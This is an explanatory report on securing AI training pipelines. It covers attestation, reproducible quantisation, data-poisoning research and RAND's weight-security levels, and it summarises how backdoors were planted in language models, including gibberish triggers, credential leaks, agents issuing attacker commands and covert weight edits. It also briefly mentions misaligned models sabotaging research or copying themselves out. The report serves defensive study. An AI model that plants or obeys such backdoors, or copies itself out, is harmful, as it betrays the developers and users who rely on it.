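AIBoMGen, a research platform from Ghent University, records the training run itself instead of leaving this to the trainer. Trainers can upload a dataset, a model and settings, but they can't run their own code on the training machines. The platform trains the model with a fixed program inside an isolated container. It hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment, and signs an in-toto attestation and a bill of materials. If a trainer uploaded four files, the record would list all four. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to all the artefacts, and that producing the records added negligible overhead.

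The platform greatly restricts what developers can do. It supports only classification and regression tasks (sorting items into categories and predicting numbers) on tables and images, with one software framework, TensorFlow. A developer could not use it to train a language model with custom code. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that is not ready for production. Users must also trust the platform's operator instead of the developer, and a dishonest operator could sign false records. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency might back such a service. But even an honest operator would record only the hash of a poisoned dataset, and a user who has never seen the dataset can't tell from its hash what it contains.

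Other research systems rely on hardware instead. Atlas, for instance, uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Such hardware could eventually let trainers run a wider range of their own code and still produce a reliable record. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that it adds cost, ties developers to particular suppliers and has a history of security flaws. They treat it as a possible later addition to AIBoMGen. This seems sensible, because a fixed program is too restrictive for most serious training.

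One simple check is to repeat the training and compare the results, but repeated runs rarely give identical weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the trainer lied. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for ways to solve this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They use the term "proof of training data" for a method that can convince an outsider of which data produced a model.

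In one approach, the trainer gives a verifier the training data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier retrains short stretches of the run and checks whether each ends close to the next checkpoint. The trainer must also commit in advance to the random seed, the starting number that fixes choices such as data order. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could try many seeds and pick one that suited an attack.

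The verifier can also test the checkpoints directly. For a while after training on a passage, a model predicts that passage unusually well. If a checkpoint doesn't do this for the passages supposedly used just before it, the trainer probably used something else. In the invented example, the trainer did use all three listed files, so the model would pass this test. The verifier could expose the lie only by repeating a stretch of training that included extra.txt. Even then, a small addition might go unnoticed if the verifier has to allow for small differences between machines.

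OPEN-1B, the training run that anyone can recheck bit for bit, shows how to remove that allowance. The verifier must still decide how much to recheck. Liu and Tsai apply a standard formula for spot checks to pieces of a compressed model, and it works equally well for stretches of training. If a trainer has tampered with *m* stretches and the verifier rechecks a random fraction *f* of the run, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

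Suppose the run has 10,000 stretches and extra.txt affects ten of them. Rechecking 1% of the run gives about a 10% chance of catching the trainer. A 95% chance requires rechecking about 26%. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which would take about 56 days to retrain, rechecking that much would take roughly two weeks on 1,024 GPUs. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching a trainer who replaced much of the dataset than one who slipped in a small poisoned file. The verifier also needs to see the data, which many commercial developers would refuse to share.

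### When the file that runs is not the file that was signed

People who run models on their own computers often use a compressed, or quantised, copy with each weight rounded to around four bits. Someone other than the original developer usually makes this copy. Its hash differs from the original's, so the original signature does not apply to it.

The person who compresses a model could sign the compressed copy, but the signature would prove only where the copy came from. A dishonest person could add a backdoor during compression, and the signature would still be valid. To show that the copy is faithful, someone else has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and get an identical file.

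Liu and Tsai measured how often published information is enough to repeat a model's conversion to GGUF, a common format for compressed models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no suitable file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. Every file was bound to fail one part of the test, because GGUF has no field for the settings used to build the conversion program. For 148 of the repositories, the full-size weights and any calibration file (statistics showing which weights matter most) were publicly available under the study's more generous rule.

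The build settings matter because they affect rounding during conversion. The program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that fits each block best. Some builds multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round after each operation. When two scales fit a block almost equally well, the difference in rounding can change which one the program chooses and therefore which weights it stores.

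Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. When they added the rounding setting and the exact precision the publisher had used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, and five matched on arm64, which many phones and Apple computers use. The file that failed on x86 came from an older version of the program, and they never found the settings that would reproduce it.

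Liu and Tsai also recalculated one model's calibration file from the same text and the same full-size weights, but none of its 186 sets of statistics exactly matched the original. Using the recalculated file changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and its hash, because a description of how to make the file isn't enough.

A verifier who accepts a nearly identical copy can miss deliberate changes to the model. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Normal differences between machines were large enough to hide about two million scattered changes from a statistical test. They also made smaller, targeted changes that none of their three tests detected, and the altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The targeted method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

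An exact comparison would catch any of these changes, and one compiler setting made it possible in the main test. With that setting, both types of processor produced identical files for all four compression types, and the loss of quality was too small to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the conversion program tested, did not use this setting by default. The tests covered only llama.cpp and mostly one family of models, so the result may not carry over to compression methods that run on GPUs.

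Liu and Tsai recommend that the converter sign a manifest of the original weights, the calibration file, the compression recipe and the build settings. Independent parties would then repeat the conversion and publish the results in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to do it themselves. This would expose a dishonest converter but not a dishonest developer, who can prepare a full-size model that behaves normally until someone compresses it. An honest converter would then produce the harmful version, and everyone who repeated the conversion would get the same file.

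### Provenance and behavioural testing

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on the risks of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

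Someone may have modified or repackaged a model before a company downloads it. Tests can't show that the downloaded copy is the file the developer published, because an altered copy could give the same answers to every input the testers chose. A signature can show this, so companies should check it first. If a model has no signature, the two companies advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

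A recent demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery is a good test of this advice. The company used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When triggered inside a coding tool, the model leaked the project's credentials.

Suppose Alibaba had signed the original and a criminal passed off the altered copy as the original. The signature check would fail immediately, whereas testers would miss the backdoor unless they tried the trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice is right in this case, and it holds however small the change is, because a hash would reveal a change to even one weight. In another experiment that Help Net Security reports, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's weights.

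If an insider had planted the same backdoor before Alibaba signed the model, the downloaded file would match the published one exactly and the signature would be valid. A company that checked only the signature would therefore accept the poisoned model. Behavioural testing might still find the backdoor, although the chance is small if the trigger is unusual. The Microsoft and NVIDIA argument is a reason to check signatures first, but not a reason to trust a model because it passed that check.

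If the signature is valid, the company no longer has to worry about everyone who handled the file after the developer signed it, only about the developer's own pipeline. For many open-weight models, it can learn little about that pipeline. F5 Labs researchers, quoted by Help Net Security on Chinese open-weight models, point out that most developers don't disclose their training data and that users have no guarantee of the pipeline's integrity. An attestation would supply some of the missing information if the company trusted whoever made it.

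The signer may also have built on someone else's work. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* cites NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which public documents show started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. A signature from NVIDIA on one of these models would prove that NVIDIA approved the file but would not by itself reveal that Alibaba had trained part of it. CoSAI's second level of signing, which links a model to its dependencies, is meant for cases like this.

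Cisco examines whether such family relationships remain detectable after further training and release by another publisher. If they do, examining a model could provide evidence of its ancestry where records are missing, which would weaken the broadest reading of the Microsoft and NVIDIA claim. It would not replace a signature, because a copy with a small backdoor would share nearly all of the original's weights and would probably look like a close relative.

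Besides provenance, Microsoft and NVIDIA's paper recommends monitoring models after deployment and keeping protections that a company can update quickly, such as access restrictions and filters on inputs and outputs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for evaluating models developed with Microsoft and other partners. For the signed but poisoned model, restricting access may be the more dependable protection, because a coding assistant that has no access to credentials can't leak them, even if nobody finds the backdoor.

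## Experiments on poisoned training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor with about 250 documents in every size of model they tested. This is evidence against the earlier view that large models are hard to poison. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, and 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens, far more than most attackers could slip in.

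### The 250-document study

The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. Without the phrase, the model behaved normally. Souly and colleagues chose this simple behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, so they trained the largest on 260 billion tokens. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice that number of tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

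The researchers scored the attack by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger indicated visibly degraded text, and 250 poisoned documents produced increases of more than 200 at all four model sizes. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

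Two other backdoors followed the same pattern. The team resumed training a half-trained open Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and added poisoned samples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. In the fine-tuning experiments, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result.

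If the finding holds for larger models, larger training sets are easier to poison, because a bigger crawl takes in more pages that strangers can write to, while the attacker needs no more documents than before. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the main experiment produced gibberish rather than data theft, in models much smaller than frontier ones. The experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour.

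### Later results on how much poison an attacker needs

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that completes tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue an attacker's command. The trigger was either an ordinary string that could occur in folder names on the victim's machine or a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads.

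With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the ordinary trigger and 10.5% of those containing the rare trigger. But 0.1% is a large amount, roughly 500,000 documents, given that Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% with 2,500.

When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger attack with 250 documents. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor also had to survive fine-tuning, and they did not test the ordinary trigger with less poison. Even so, 250 looks like the number needed for one simple backdoor rather than a general threshold. Hu and colleagues also trained all three models on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't show whether the number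 needed for a complex behaviour stays constant as datasets grow.

The share of poisoned data matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fitted Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* change with model size and training length. If *a* were 0.5, for instance, cutting the poisoned share to a quarter would halve the rise in perplexity. An attacker of this kind would generally need more poison for a larger dataset, unlike one who plants a backdoor.

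Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never responded in German. A third copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

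Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data strengthens the trigger's effect by providing contrast. If every example contains both the task and the name, the model can't learn which of them goes with German. Clean examples of the same task without the name let the model link German to the name. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tests, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers to prompts containing the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

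### Why spot checks miss the poison

If *m* of a dataset's *N* documents are poisoned and a reviewer reads *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*n*. The same calculation applies to spot checks on a training run.

If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 has about a 0.25% chance of finding one. Reading a million raises the chance to 22%. A 95% chance requires reading about 12 million documents, which at one minute each would take one person around 100 years of full-time work. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises poison on sight, but the more effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments read like ordinary prose. A reviewer who recognised only half of the poisoned documents would have to read twice as many documents for the same chance of finding one.

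Provenance records can greatly narrow the search. If all 250 documents came from one website with 100,000 pages in the dataset, reading about 1,200 of that site's pages would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the developer would need a reason to suspect that site, and an attacker can spread the poison over thousands of sites.

Automated filters can check every document, but an attacker can compensate by posting more poisoned ones. In the gibberish experiment, a filter that removed 60% of the poison would have cut 250 documents to 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker who expected such a filter could post 625 documents instead. If the filter removed 99%, the attacker would need to post 25,000. The attack would then take more work and be easier to notice, but it would still be possible.

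### Three routes into web-scale datasets

Most poisoning experiments start with poisoned data already in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that an outsider could use to put it there.

The first attack exploits expired domain names. Many image datasets are only lists of links and captions, because storing billions of images is expensive and raises copyright problems. Users download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. If a website's domain has expired, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who downloads it see different content.

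"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examines ten datasets and finds that $60 a year would buy enough web domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each. The researchers bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of a 400-million-image dataset and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had used this attack maliciously and found none.

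In the second attack, frontrunning, an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before Wikipedia copies it into one of the twice-monthly snapshots that AI developers train on. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order, so the attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit they revert after the article is copied stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although Wikipedia would probably block anyone who made that many malicious edits.

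Wikipedia is a small part of most training data. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind the Olmo 3 models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at comment sections on ordinary websites, and estimated how many poisoned comments would reach a training dataset:

- 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 crawled pages had a comment system.
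- 71.9% of the simulated comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of those then passed the filters that Olmo 3's developers use.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. An attacker who tried pages at random would have to visit about 186,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, but only about 6,300 of those pages would accept a comment. An automated program could post that many comments.

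Graf and colleagues use the 250-document figure as their target, which probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because their comments averaged 37.5 words while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

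### What hashing stops, and what it costs

Hashing stops split-view poisoning. If the person who compiles a dataset publishes each image's hash along with its link, a user's software can reject any image that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Publishing hashes only helps if the download software checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the programs people used to download the images did not check them.

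Hashes don't detect frontrunning or poisoned comments, because the poison is in the data before anyone computes the hash. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues instead propose changing when snapshots are taken and released. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them, assuming that editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and that the attacker doesn't repeat the edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Both defences depend on editors noticing the malicious edit, which is less likely in languages with few moderators.

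A hash check rejects any file that has changed, even for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues had the original files, downloaded in 2018, for a dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, mostly because websites had resized or recompressed them. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but it would also let through poisoned images that an attacker had adjusted to produce the same hash. A developer with enough storage and the necessary rights can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy from the start.

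### Using provenance to find the poison

Provenance can also help after poison has entered a dataset. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed a defence based on it in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), which the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites. The defence groups the data by source and tests each group's effect on the model. A developer might train one model on all the data and another without one supplier's data, then compare their scores. If the model improves without that supplier's data, the developer has reason to investigate the supplier.

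A test like this works only if the source labels are true, the poison is concentrated in some groups rather than spread evenly, and the developer has test data that reveals the harm. The last condition is hard to meet for a backdoor. At the largest model size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so comparing scores would not have identified the poisoned source.

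The German experiment shows another weakness of testing data by source. If one supplier provided the poisoned lists and another provided the clean ones, a model trained on either supplier's data alone would never answer in German, so testing each source separately would find nothing. Leaving out one supplier at a time would mislead even a developer who already knew the trigger, because the German answers would disappear whichever supplier was missing, making both look equally responsible. Testing by source is therefore better suited to finding bad data that lowers general quality than to finding backdoors. It is also expensive, since each group requires another training run.

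Newer methods trace a known fault back to the training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on a fine-tuning dataset of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, the method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while other methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. To use the method, a developer must already have such a prompt and have kept the exact data used in training.

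*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents a similar tool, CodeTracer, for models that complete code. It looks for the fine-tuning examples behind a malicious completion without knowing the attacker's method in advance. Because another language model does the analysis, the developer has to trust that model too.

Once tracing has identified the harmful examples, the developer can use provenance records to find where they came from and which other models they affected. Tracing and provenance records help only after someone notices the fault, and a well-chosen trigger may never appear in ordinary use.

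Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance earlier, when developers filter their data. A developer could remove comments before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Comparing crawls assumes the earlier copy was clean. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures, so nobody knows how much poison or useful text they would remove.

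### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether pretraining backdoors survive fine-tuning as inconclusive, and they did not test this on their own backdoors. In the Pythia experiment, they did continue training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues suggested that gibberish backdoors survive fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues also found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had planted theirs after pretraining.

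The 2026 experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues put their models through the three kinds of fine-tuning used for Olmo 3, with clean data that included safety examples, and found that larger models kept the backdoor better. After all three stages, the ordinary trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which had 4 billion weights. The largest model's rate had barely changed from 92.0% after the first stage and 91.3% after the second. Right after pretraining, the trigger rarely worked because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation, so a developer who tested only the base model would probably have missed the backdoor.

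Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, with clean fine-tuning removing more of the poison's effect in the larger model. Their poisoned text favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus, and also made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. In a model with 65 million weights, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning reduced this increase to 7.4 points. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuning reduced it from 19.0 points to 2.6.

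The results may differ because the poison planted different behaviours. A preference between companies can show up in any answer that mentions them, so general fine-tuning has many chances to alter it. A backdoor stays inactive during fine-tuning if its trigger never appears there, so the training is unlikely to change it. Nobody has tested this explanation by planting both kinds of poison in the same models. The two teams also measured success differently. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked once in 32 attempts, which favours the attacker. A cautious checklist would not treat clean fine-tuning as a substitute for control over the pretraining data.

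### Backdoors in models that anyone can download

An attacker who starts from a finished open-weight model needs far fewer resources than one who poisons pretraining. ProjectDiscovery made its credential-leaking version of Qwen on a rented GPU. Help Net Security quotes its researchers as warning users of such a model that "almost nothing you run today would notice."

BadEngram, a backdoor developed by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, targets a memory component that some newer models use to recall what they learned. In a separate test, the researchers confined a backdoor to this component of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so a security scan that skipped the component would have missed it.

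A small amount of poisoned fine-tuning data can also change a model's behavior. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports tests on 12 models in which ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, biased the answers to one writing task. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and for 11 of the models its best version succeeded more than 70% of the time. Scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original. A company that fine-tunes on 1,000 examples from contractors or customers could read all of them, which is impossible for a web crawl.

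### From experiments to commercial training runs

Some of these results should apply at any scale. The sampling formula does not depend on model size, and commercial developers have little reason to rely on benchmark scores to reveal a backdoor, since those scores barely changed in any experiment that measured them.

It is less certain that a fixed number of poisoned documents would work against the largest models. The biggest dataset in the 2025 study had 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's cleaned pool was about 35 times that size. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating from models of up to 4 billion weights. They also note that many developers now finish pretraining on selected, high-quality data, and that the effect of this on poison is unknown. The extra clean text might weaken a backdoor, as it did in the Pythia experiment.

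No study described here followed an attack from a public web page to a commercial model. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues added poison directly to the dataset. Graf and colleagues simulated data collection with one public set of filters, then trained small models on a separate, controlled amount of poison. Commercial developers keep their filters secret, which makes it harder for attackers to plan around them and for outsiders to judge how well they work.

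The defences have had even less testing at scale. Hashing has a clear record of catching altered downloads, but the tracing result above comes from 5,000 fine-tuning examples rather than billions of web pages. To test provenance controls directly, researchers could plant the same poison in two pretraining pipelines, apply the controls in only one, and compare the finished models. This would be affordable at the model sizes Graf and colleagues used, where training the largest model took about nine hours on four machines.

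## Access controls and the theft of models

An outsider can poison a web crawl without entering the developer's systems, but stealing the weights usually requires breaking into those systems or recruiting someone who works there. The value of the weights can justify the effort. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run a stolen copy of such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

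The evidence on theft is weaker than the evidence on poisoning because it comes mainly from expert judgement and developers' descriptions of their own security, not from experiments.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They used the interviews and published sources to list 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a route if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public.

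The experts then estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each route against an average technology company with basic security. For bribery, they gave amateurs at most a 20% chance, criminal groups 60–80%, and the most capable states more than 80%. A bribe counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other defences still protect them. RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion, since many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

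RAND used these estimates to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources assumed | Examples of controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access limits and logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outside security firms |
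| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computation |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, no unsupervised access |

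The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a certification standard, so a developer that claims to be "at SL3" has not passed any official test.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of every layer failing would be 1% with two layers and 0.01% with four. But layers that share an administrator or a piece of software can fail together, so a developer can't assume this much protection from the number of layers alone.

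### Plans for the highest level

In a 2024 report, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what the level would require, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants SL5 to be an option for developers by 2028 or 2029, and one they can put in place within six months of choosing it. The March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new processor features. Like NIST's planned overlays, it adapts the controls in SP 800-53.

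The draft has a wider scope than the 2024 report, which deals only with theft and leaves out data poisoning. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the data and code that enter the training environment. They count AI models among the possible insiders because a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but the draft has no controls specific to that threat.

### Controlling who can read, change and copy

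Separating read permission from write permission hinders both theft and poisoning. A data-cleaning program, for example, must read raw text and write cleaned text, but it doesn't need to read the weights. A training job must read the dataset and save new checkpoints, but it doesn't need permission to overwrite the old ones.

RAND's 2026 guide links least privilege mainly to poisoning threats, though its explanation also mentions theft. Official guidance from 2026 extends least privilege to AI agents that work in training environments.

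Read access is hard to restrict because researchers work with the weights every day. At SL3, RAND would require even authorised staff to use the weights only through interfaces that the security team has checked. For fine-tuning, one interface could accept inputs and return the results from the model's last layer. A second could accept gradients, which show how those results should change, and pass them back through the model. Researchers could then do much of their work without opening the weights file.

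An interface to a model's weights needs careful design, because even a function that returns a single weight could let someone extract the whole model through repeated calls. RAND therefore also suggests limiting the number of people with each kind of access: at most 100 who can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can copy them.

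Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login remains useful. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password or a digital key. If a key expires after an hour, a thief who finds it in an old file the next day can't use it. RAND recommends for SL3 that nobody have permanent access and that staff renew their permissions periodically.

This control does little to hinder theft or poisoning if the attacker acts quickly. An hour is long enough to copy a very large model over a fast connection, and uploading 250 poisoned documents takes seconds. An attacker who controls an employee's laptop can also wait for the employee to log in again.

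Two-person approval prevents one person from carrying out a sensitive action alone. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. Copying the full weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography. For instance, a system could split a decryption key between two people so that neither half works by itself.

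Requiring approval to copy the weights hinders theft if the requirement covers every way of copying them. RAND warns about bypasses such as a "force submit" button or a second tool that opens the same files without approval. An attacker might also take over two employees' computers and use one to approve a request from the other overnight. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect, so that other staff have time to notice and object.

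The same control can make it harder for insiders to poison training data. A second person can question an unexplained change in the mix of data sources, or refuse a dataset from an unapproved supplier. But a reviewer is unlikely to notice a few hundred poisoned documents in a large web crawl, and may approve them with the rest of the data.

Logs help investigators find out who copied or changed a file, unless the person responsible can edit the logs, as administrators often can. At SL2, RAND requires a logging system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. At SL4, the training systems send their log entries to a separate network through a data diode, a device that physically carries data in only one direction, so an administrator on the training side can't delete entries that have been sent.

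These logs help with both theft and tampering, but mostly after the event. They could show which account replaced a dataset and which training runs used it. If poisoned data arrived through an ordinary web crawl, however, the logs would show only that the crawler ran normally.

### Isolated networks and protected hardware

Isolation puts the training systems on a network with few or no connections to other computers, so malicious code there cannot easily contact its author or send out the weights. RAND's 2026 guide therefore links isolation to preventing model theft.

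Thiergart and colleagues propose two zones, both cut off from the internet. The model's weights would stay in "weight enclaves", used for training and fine-tuning, where staff could run only code that had passed testing and carried a valid signature. A larger network would surround the enclaves, and researchers could try out new code there without direct access to the weights. AI models would also design and run experiments in this outer zone, on machines with limited privileges.

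Isolation does much less to stop poisoning, because training data has to be brought in from outside. In the draft, all outside data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it there and quarantines anything suspicious, and people review all or a sample of the quarantined data. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The poisoning experiments support this, since some of the most effective poison looked like ordinary text.

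Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before using them. Anyone who controls the computer at that moment may be able to copy the weights from its memory. To prevent this, confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the processor, which the machine's administrators can't read.

RAND specifies that, for this to work, the decryption key must never leave the protected area and only approved, signed code may run there. When the model answers questions, that code should return only the answer. Before sending the weights, the developer can request an attestation from the processor that it is genuine and running approved software.

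RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but in 2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use on AI processors. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depends on a separate protected area in the computer's main processor. Chip makers generally do not claim to protect against attackers who physically tamper with the hardware. No current product prevents an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

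Protected hardware mainly hinders theft. It can also stop an administrator from altering the weights in memory, but it does not prevent training on poisoned data that the approved code loads.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A model's size makes it harder to steal. Frontier models were already around a terabyte or larger in 2024, far bigger than the passwords and customer records that thieves usually take. Developers can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This limit doesn't prevent poisoning, which involves incoming data, and does little to protect a model's design, which an engineer might be able to memorise.

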